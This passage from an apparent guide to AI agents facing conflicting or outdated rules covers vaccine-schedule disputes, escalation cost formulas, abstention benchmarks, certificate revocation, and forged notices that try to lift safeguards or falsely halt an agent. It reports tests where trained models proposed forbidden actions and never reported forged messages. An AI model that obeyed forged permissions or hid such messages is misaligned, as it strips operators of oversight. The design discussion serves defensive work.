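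### Childhood vaccines in the United States

American vaccine recommendations in 2026 show how an agent can go wrong by choosing the newest or most senior source. For decades, parents could rely on one national schedule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, published it, usually on the advice of ACIP, a committee of outside experts. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a professional body for children's doctors, endorsed it. In January 2026, the AAP declined to endorse the CDC's schedule and issued its own. According to Drug Topics (2026), this was their first split since they pledged in 1993 to keep a single schedule.

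Federal sources also disagree with one another. On 5 January the US health department cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, according to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*. AHCJ (2026), an association of health journalists, explains that a federal judge blocked the new schedule and the health secretary's appointments to ACIP in March, and that the ruling restored the schedule in place before June 2025. On 10 August President Trump signed an order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), that again lists 11 diseases for routine vaccination.

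The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* describes the blocked changes as "stayed". A stay suspends a rule while a case continues, without repealing it. If a higher court lifts the stay, the January schedule could take effect again without anyone reissuing it. An agent's store needs a separate status for suspended rules, with a link to the case, because an end date would suggest that the rule had permanently ended.

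The case was still open in the autumn. At a hearing on 6 October, the administration's lawyer argued that the judge had improperly hamstrung the committee, according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. One appeals judge could not tell what authority the lower court's order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a judge in California allowed a coalition of states to proceed with a separate challenge to the cuts. The policy questions were still unresolved on 10 November, according to the IDSA Reporter headline *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

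The right source depends on what the parent wants to know. The August order does not revise the CDC's schedule, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Groom, and it only advises states to review their own requirements. An agent that always preferred higher-ranking and newer sources would still follow the order, because it comes from the president and is the newest of these documents.

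| Parent's question | Who can settle it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which vaccines does my child need for school? | The state | Look up the state's current requirements |
| Which vaccines must my health plan cover in full? | Federal law, which for most plans refers to ACIP's recommendations | Explain that the August order did not change this |
| What is on the CDC's schedule? | The CDC, subject to the courts | Check whether the stay still holds, then use the matching version |
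| Should my baby have the rotavirus vaccine? | The parents, with a doctor's advice | Show both recommendations and their issuers |

To find which vaccines a school requires, an agent may have to find the state's rule and then whichever schedule that rule refers to. The epidemiologist Jennifer Layden explains in *WashU Expert* that no federal agency has the legal power to set school requirements (Parker, 2026). But many federal and state laws refer to the recommendations of the CDC and ACIP. By August, 30 states (counting Washington, DC) had moved away from federal recommendations for at least one vaccine, according to KFF.

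The conflict over the rotavirus vaccine is real. The order leaves the family and a clinician to decide together, while the AAP recommends protection against rotavirus, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Neither body can overrule the other's medical advice, so none of the three precedence rules applies.

By contrast, the dispute about measles, mumps and rubella vaccines makes no practical difference yet. The order favours three separate injections, while the AAP advises combination vaccines where appropriate. But the order's advice applies only once separate vaccines are available in the United States, and KFF notes that none is licensed there.

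### Answer, show the conflict, abstain or escalate

An agent that finds a real conflict has four options. It can answer if a precedence rule clearly settles the matter, as with the policy that sets "one limit for all offices". It can answer and show the conflict, which suits the rotavirus question because the parents will decide. It can abstain and explain what is missing. Or it can escalate, passing the decision and the evidence to someone entitled to decide. Escalation fits when the agent has to act and the choice belongs to neither the agent nor the user.

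Models do not reliably abstain on their own. Schuster and colleagues repeated their main test with a third option, "Can't be answered". The tables gave no way to tell which source was right, yet nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of about 12% or less. An operator therefore has to specify when the agent should abstain.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose a wrong action costs L and asking a person costs C, including the delay. If the agent is right with probability p, acting without asking costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs C, provided that the person gives the right answer. Asking is therefore cheaper when

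(1 − p)L > C, or p < 1 − C/L.

With L = $5,000 and C = $50, the threshold is 1 − 0.01, or 99%. An agent that is 97% sure should still ask, because acting would cost $150 on average.

The formula can mislead if the operator applies it to one case at a time, so the agent should count all the cases that one ruling would settle. If the true limit under the unclearly worded policy is $180, approving a $210 bill from Oslo wastes $30. Asking costs $50, so an agent that considered only that bill would never ask. But every Oslo bill raises the same doubt. If 400 similar bills arrive each year and the agent always reads the policy the same way, a mistake costs $12,000 a year and the threshold rises to 99.6%.

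### Why the model's confidence may mislead

The agent has to estimate p. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 99 of every 100 answers given with 99% confidence are correct. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time would pass the threshold, act without asking and lose an average of $500 per case, ten times the cost of asking.

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. An agent with conflicting documents is in a similar position, so perfect agreement in a test without those documents is weak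 evidence of how accurately it will answer with them.

Xu and colleagues got a better indicator by also asking about related facts. When other agents pressured Qwen2.5 32B, its accuracy fell 16 points on the 35% of questions where it handled the related facts best and 26 points on the 35% where it handled them worst. Their tests used only facts that do not change over time, so keeping the original answer was always right. If a rule has been amended, a model that keeps its original answer may be wrong.

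An operator can check an agent's calibration against past cases, but a high threshold requires many of them. By the 3/n rule from the tests of outdated sources, the operator needs about 300 cases without an error to show that the agent's error rate is below 1%. Few companies have 300 past conflicts with known answers.

### When the right precedent is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models abstain when none of the available authorities fits. The test uses CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick which of five candidate holdings (the points that cases decided) the court cited it for. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings applies, to 5,314 excerpts. In 1,670 of these, chosen at random, Demir made the sixth option correct by replacing the right holding with a similar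 one from another case.

Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which were introduced in September 2026 and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows both kinds of error for all four decision models and four of the six language models.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there |
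|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 61% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language | 86% | 2% |

Even Jev, the most cautious model, picked a wrong holding in nearly a third of the cases where it should have abstained, and abstained in a quarter of the cases it could have answered. Gemini was nearly as good at noticing a missing holding and abstained unnecessarily far less often. Demir ran the language models with the least reasoning each allows, and most were their makers' cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better. Replacing a holding is also only one way for authority to be missing, since an overruled case, for instance, would still be among the candidates.

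Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of excerpts to 9.4%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. But the share of excerpts sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of each error. Demir scores each policy as

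k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is, so it corresponds to L/C. On these figures, the two models together beat Gemini alone once k exceeds about 1.1. But sending every excerpt to a person causes no wrong citations and about 69 unnecessary reviews per 100 excerpts, because the right holding was present in about 69% of them. That beats the two models once k exceeds about 6. At $5,000 and $50, k is 100, so a person should check everything. Demir similarly found that at k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the excerpts to review.

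Decision models make it easier to set a threshold because they return probabilities, but these probabilities are not precise enough for a 99% threshold. Jev's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average, and a small model that Demir trained on Jev's probabilities had a gap of 2.5 points. Both gaps are larger than the 1% error rate that a 99% threshold allows, although they may be smaller at high confidence than on average.

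### Whom to ask and what to send

The agent should escalate a question to someone with the authority to settle it, who is often not the person using the agent. If one department issued both rules, the agent should ask that department. If two departments disagree, it should ask the executive above both. Only the person who gave a permission, or someone with authority over it, can confirm that it still stands. The employee who submitted the Oslo bill can supply the date of the stay, but has no authority over the limit and has a personal interest in the answer.

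An agent usually can't ask a court or a government to resolve a conflict between public bodies, so it should ask whoever is responsible for the decision, such as the company's lawyer. Each of these people needs a deputy to answer the agent while they are on holiday.

The message should let the recipient decide without searching for anything. For the Oslo bill, it could contain the following.

| Part | Example |
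|---|---|
| Decision needed | Does the $220 limit for Oslo still apply to stays from 1 September 2026? |
| Facts of the case | A $210 bill for one night in Oslo on 12 October 2026 |
| First source | Finance department memo, 2019: "Staff in Oslo may spend up to $220 a night" |
| Second source | Finance department policy, 2026: "The limit for all hotel stays is $180 a night" |
| Why it is unclear | The memo is more specific, the policy is later, and "all" may or may not include Oslo |
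| What depends on it | $30 on this bill, and about 400 similar bills a year |
| Deadline | 30 October; if nobody answers, the agent will hold the $30 and ask the deputy |
| Suggested answer | Keep the $220 limit, because the policy does not mention the memo |

The message should quote the exact wording and link to both original sources, because a summary could repeat the agent's misreading. The agent's suggestion should come last so that the recipient sees the evidence first. The agent should never treat a lack of reply as approval.

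While it waits, the agent can continue any work that does not depend on the answer. Both rules allow at least $180, so it can pay that much and hold the remaining $30. It can process bills from other cities and draft the letter it will send in either case. It should not take any step it cannot undo.

But waiting can be unsafe. A patient may need the next dose of a medicine before anyone replies, or a court deadline may pass. For such work, the operator should decide in advance what the agent does if no answer comes in time.

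### Recording the ruling

The ruling should be stored with the rules. If it stays in an email, the agent will ask the same question about the next Oslo bill. The record should include the question, the answer, who decided it and on what authority, the date it applies from, the cases it covers and the two sources it reconciles.

An agent should be careful about which cases a reply covers. If the finance director replies "approve it", that settles one bill and may have been a favour to one employee. An agent that stores the reply as "Oslo keeps its $220 limit" has made a rule that nobody issued. When a reply could be either a single approval or a general rule, the agent should ask which was meant.

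Suppose the director rules on 20 October that the $180 limit has applied in Oslo since 1 September. The clerk records this the same way as the backdated $150 limit, and the director decides separately whether to recover anything the agent has overpaid for stays in September.

The ruling also depends on the wording of the 2026 policy. If the finance department publishes a new version, the link between the ruling and the policy should prompt the agent to check whether the ruling still holds.

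### People who approve without reading

An agent that escalates too often can undermine human review. A finance director who gets a hundred requests a day will soon start approving them without reading them, and the log will show human approval for decisions that nobody reviewed.

The threshold can take this into account. Suppose the person reads a request and answers it correctly with probability r, and otherwise accepts whatever the agent suggests. Asking then costs C + (1 − r)(1 − p)L on average, so it is worth doing only when

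p < 1 − C/(rL).

With L = $5,000 and C = $50, the threshold is 99% if the person reads every request and 90% if they read one in ten. If they read one in a hundred or fewer, asking is never worth the cost. Acting without asking is still risky in that case, because an agent that is 95% sure loses an average of $250 per case, but requests that are so rarely read don't reduce that loss enough to justify their cost.

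The objection is therefore a good reason to send fewer, more useful requests. One ruling on the Oslo limit replaces 400 questions about individual bills. The finance department could make even that ruling unnecessary by adding a sentence to the policy on whether older exceptions still apply. The software in *Authorization Closure Graph* similarly kept one passenger's approval and asked only about the other passenger's higher fare.

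An operator can also measure r by occasionally sending a test request with a wrong suggestion and blocking the action whatever the answer. If the director catches 12 of 20, r is about 0.6 and the threshold is about 98.3%. If the director catches only two, the operator should send fewer requests or find more people to answer them before giving the agent more work of this kind.

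## Missing, wrong and forged information about currency

Source records, citators and archives help an agent only if their dates and links are right. A model that judges sources for itself also relies on the dates in its prompt. But software often guesses dates and links, and someone may forge some of them to get the agent to break a rule.

### How dates and links go wrong

Unique's *Automatic Document Validity Dating in RAG Systems* describes how one commercial system dates its documents. The software looks for a date in the file name, so "policy-update-20240315.docx" is treated as valid from 15 March 2024. If it finds none, it uses the file's creation date in Unique's platform, and as a last resort the current time. Any of these dates can be far from the day a rule takes effect, and none of them shows when the rule ends. If an operator uploads ten years of policies without dates in their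 file names in one afternoon, they may all get the same date.

The hotel limits show the usual errors.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes the modified date for the start date | A clerk fixes a typo in the old $150 notice in October | The old notice looks newer than the $180 one |
| Software guesses the date from the file name | The file name of the $180 notice gives 3 August, the day of approval | The agent allows $180 for a stay on 20 August, when the limit was $150 |
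| Late indexing | The $150 limit reached the index 19 days after it took effect | Until then, the agent answered $200 |
| A copy outlives the original | The finance department withdraws the $150 notice, but a guide for new employees repeats it | The search returns the guide |
| The successor doesn't name what it replaces | The policy setting "one limit for all offices" omits the Oslo memo | The memo's record has no end date |

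Checking with the issuer would catch many of these errors, but the issuer's page may not load. Ahmed and colleagues used software to try to save the official web page behind each of their 87 medical reversals. In 48 cases (55%), the page blocked the software or was unavailable. A person with an ordinary browser might have opened some of those pages, but an agent would often have the same problem as the software.

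### Checking a web certificate

Browser developers have dealt with this problem for decades. A web certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. The organisation that signs it, a certificate authority, can revoke it before it expires, for example because someone stole the private key. Revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so the browser has to check for it elsewhere. It can download the authority's revocation list, or query the authority about a single certificate using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

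If a certificate status check gets no answer, the browser can refuse the connection (hard-fail) or go ahead (soft-fail). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Networks often drop requests, and hotel wifi login pages may need a certificate whose status check the network blocks. With hard-fail, an attacker could also take down many websites by overloading a single status service.

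But an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually block the status check too, so soft-fail stops protecting users when they need it. ImperialViolet (2012) compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

The 2014 post makes an exception for signed programs and documents that arrive by email, because the sender usually can't block the recipient's check. The same applies to an agent reading an emailed policy, so a status check is worth attempting even if the agent sometimes has to proceed without an answer. The agent should take the address for the check from its own source record, since a forger could put a false one in the document.

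A stricter design, OCSP Must-Staple, required websites to send a recent status statement with their certificates and browsers to refuse the connection if the statement was missing. It never gained wide browser support, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* by ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority.

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each request revealed to the authority which website someone was visiting. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google's certificate authority planned to do the same but postponed the change to May 2026 for customers who still depended on OCSP, according to *October 2025* (Google Trust Services, 2025).

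Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs and checks it locally. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that the downloads total about 300 kB a day, with updates every 12 hours, and that the online (OCSP) checks they replace typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. Google selects only about 1% of revocations for Chrome's list. Mozilla argues that a partial list is unsafe because about half of all revocations give no reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. An operator who wanted to send agents only the important policy withdrawals would have the same difficulty.

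Even a genuine issuer can publish the wrong status. In 2022, Let's Encrypt issued no new certificate revocation lists for two of its signing certificates for about 11 days (Let's Encrypt, *2022.11.08 End Entity CRLs Not Reissued On Time*, 2022). In June 2026, a database fault temporarily left recent revocations off its lists (Let's Encrypt, *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials*, 2026). An agent that treated a missing entry as proof of validity would have accepted a revoked certificate both times. It could have detected the first fault, but not the second, from the list's date.

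### Certificates that expire within days

The industry has decided to rely less on revocation and more on expiry. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No member opposed the change, and five authorities abstained. The limit has been 200 days for many certificates since March 2026, according to UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025).

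CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and that this information is more likely to have changed as time passes. Revocation works only if several parties act in time, whereas a browser can enforce an expiry date by itself.

Let's Encrypt offers optional certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" and presents the short lifetime as a way to limit the damage from a stolen key. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make these certificates the default, because not every website has automated its renewals.

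Expiry helps only if an impostor would fail the renewal check. ImperialViolet points out that an attacker who has taken over a website can also pass a certificate authority's test of who controls it, and so obtain new certificates.

### What the two designs cost an agent

An operator can copy either design by having the agent look up the status at each use or by letting trust expire unless the issuer renews it.

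Lookups make the agent depend on the issuer's service. If each lookup fails with probability f and a task needs n of them, an agent that stops at any failure will stop in

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of its tasks. With f = 0.5% and n = 40, that is 18%. Lookups also reveal what the agent is working on. A law firm's agent that asks an outside service about a case discloses that the case matters to one of the firm's clients.

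An agent whose permission has an expiry time can work offline until then. Suppose the permission lasts for time T and the software renews it every R. At any moment, it has between T − R and T left. The agent can keep working for that long if the issuer's service fails, but it can also keep acting for that long after the issuer withdraws the permission, so an operator who shortens one period also shortens the other.

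| What expires | Lifetime | Renewed every | Time left at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Let's Encrypt certificate | 90 days | 60 days | 30 to 90 days |
| Six-day certificate | 160 hours | About 60 hours | 100 to 160 hours |
| An agent's permission to make payments | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |

On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates after finding that some of its signing certificates lacked a required field. Taylor (2026), in *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next*, reports that the interruption lasted about two and a half hours and warns that six-day certificates make such outages more dangerous. On the renewal intervals Taylor gives, which the table uses, even six-day certificates had days left before they expired, but an agent with permissions that last one hour would have stopped working within the hour.

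Expiry suits permissions better than rules. A manager can grant a permission that ends tonight, but a statute doesn't lapse because nobody renewed its entry in an index. For a rule, only the confirmation of its status should expire, which prompts a new check, as a review date does. Frequent confirmation also creates work. A finance department that had to reconfirm 60 policies every month would do 720 checks a year, and nearly all of them would find no change.

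A list of withdrawals, like Firefox's, avoids most of this work. The finance department publishes a dated list of the notices it has withdrawn, and each agent downloads it twice a day. A withdrawal may take up to 12 hours to reach an agent, so an agent still needs to check for withdrawals immediately before doing anything irreversible. If that check fails, the agent should hold the action, but an agent that is only answering a question can answer and include the date of the last successful check.

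### Forged notices and genuine signatures

A false notice may claim to replace a genuine rule or cancel a safeguard, such as a second approval for large payments. If software drops every document that a newer one claims to supersede, it would hide the genuine rule from the agent.

A digital signature prevents some of this by letting the agent confirm that the holder of the issuer's private key signed exactly this text. But it doesn't show that the text still applies. If the finance department signed the $200 hotel notice in January 2025, the signature still verifies today because the text hasn't changed, so someone could mislead an agent by resending the old notice. A signed status statement has the same weakness. ImperialViolet describes how an attacker can save a "still valid" reply from before a revocation and present it until it expires, so such statements need a date and must expire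 soon after they are issued.

A signature on a withdrawal notice doesn't show that the signer had the power to withdraw the rule. Each certificate revocation list covers the certificates of a single issuer, so one authority can't use its list to revoke another's certificates. An agent can similarly accept a withdrawal notice only from the rule's issuer or from a body with recorded power over the rule, such as a court or head office. A branch manager's memo would fail this test even with a valid signature. The operator has to record these powers in advance, because a forger can write any claim of authority into the notice.

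### Why a stop message needs less proof than a permission

A supervisor who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may have no time to sign a message. *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) studies a policy that allows for this by requiring less proof to stop the agent than to give it new powers. The policy therefore treats weakly authenticated messages, whose sender the agent can't properly confirm, differently depending on whether they would stop the agent or expand its powers.

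| Weakly authenticated message | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "Stop", or "your permission is revoked" | Suspend the affected actions |
| "You now have permission" | Change nothing and report the message |
| "This evidence is no longer valid" | Change nothing and report the message |
| "The earlier problem has been fixed" | Keep the action suspended and report the message |

The text of a document can never expand the agent's authority. The agent can resume a suspended action only after it receives an authenticated message identifying the problem that caused the suspension, and only if no other problem still blocks the action. New evidence can't lift a stop or restore a revoked permission.

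*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) describes the simulated purchasing tasks used to test the policy. The prompt states the policy in full, lists what each action depends on and marks which messages are authenticated. After each event, the model decides whether to proceed with, suspend or resume each action, among other options. Abouzahra tested three ordinary models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trained four versions of the smallest, one on an original set of examples and three on a set enriched with harder cases.

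| Measure | Ordinary models | Original examples | Enriched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the policy | 45–63% | 77–82% | 81–92% |
| Required suspensions made | 0–6% | 46–57% | 56–86% |
| Needless suspensions when other support remained, of 34 | 0 | 26 | 0–1 |
| Independent permissions respected after another was revoked, of 18 | 6–15 | 12 | 6–9 |

The third row covers cases such as a purchase that could rely on either of two certificates, only one of which had failed. The ordinary models' perfect score there means little, because they hardly ever suspended anything. Training on the original examples taught the model to suspend too readily. Training on the enriched examples fixed that error, but the resulting models still often stopped work that had its own valid permission, and they proposed at least one forbidden action in 19% to 55% of scenarios, depending on the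 model and the set of tasks.

None of the four trained models reported any of the illegitimate messages it should have flagged. Even if a model like these correctly ignored a forged permission, the operator would not learn that someone had sent one.

These results come from small models and a single training run for each version. In Santos-Grueiro's test of withdrawn approvals, much stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so the ordinary models' failure to suspend may be largely due to their small size. The environment marked each message as authenticated or not, so the test also doesn't show whether a model could recognise a forgery.

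The policy's main cost is that anyone who can get a false stop message to the agent can halt its work. The scoring treats suspension as the right response even if the message is false, so the results don't measure this cost. Suppose a needless halt costs H, ignoring a genuine stop costs L, and the message is genuine with probability q. Halting is the cheaper choice when

q > H / (H + L).

If a needless halt costs $50 (H) and ignoring a genuine stop message costs $5,000 (L), the agent should obey a message that has even a 1% chance of being genuine. But someone who sends a false stop every hour can keep the agent idle all day, which makes H much larger. In medical work, a halt may also be dangerous. An operator can reduce the cost of halting by having the agent suspend only the actions the message names, then ask the supposed sender through a known channel whether the message is real.

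The agent also has to judge a message by its effect, not its wording. "Your permission to pay hotel bills is revoked" reduces what the agent may do, so the agent can obey at once and check afterwards. "The $180 hotel limit is revoked" removes a restriction, so the agent should keep applying the limit until the finance department confirms the change. Similarly, an order to stop the nightly backup or the fraud checks switches off a safeguard, so it needs the same proof as a new permission.
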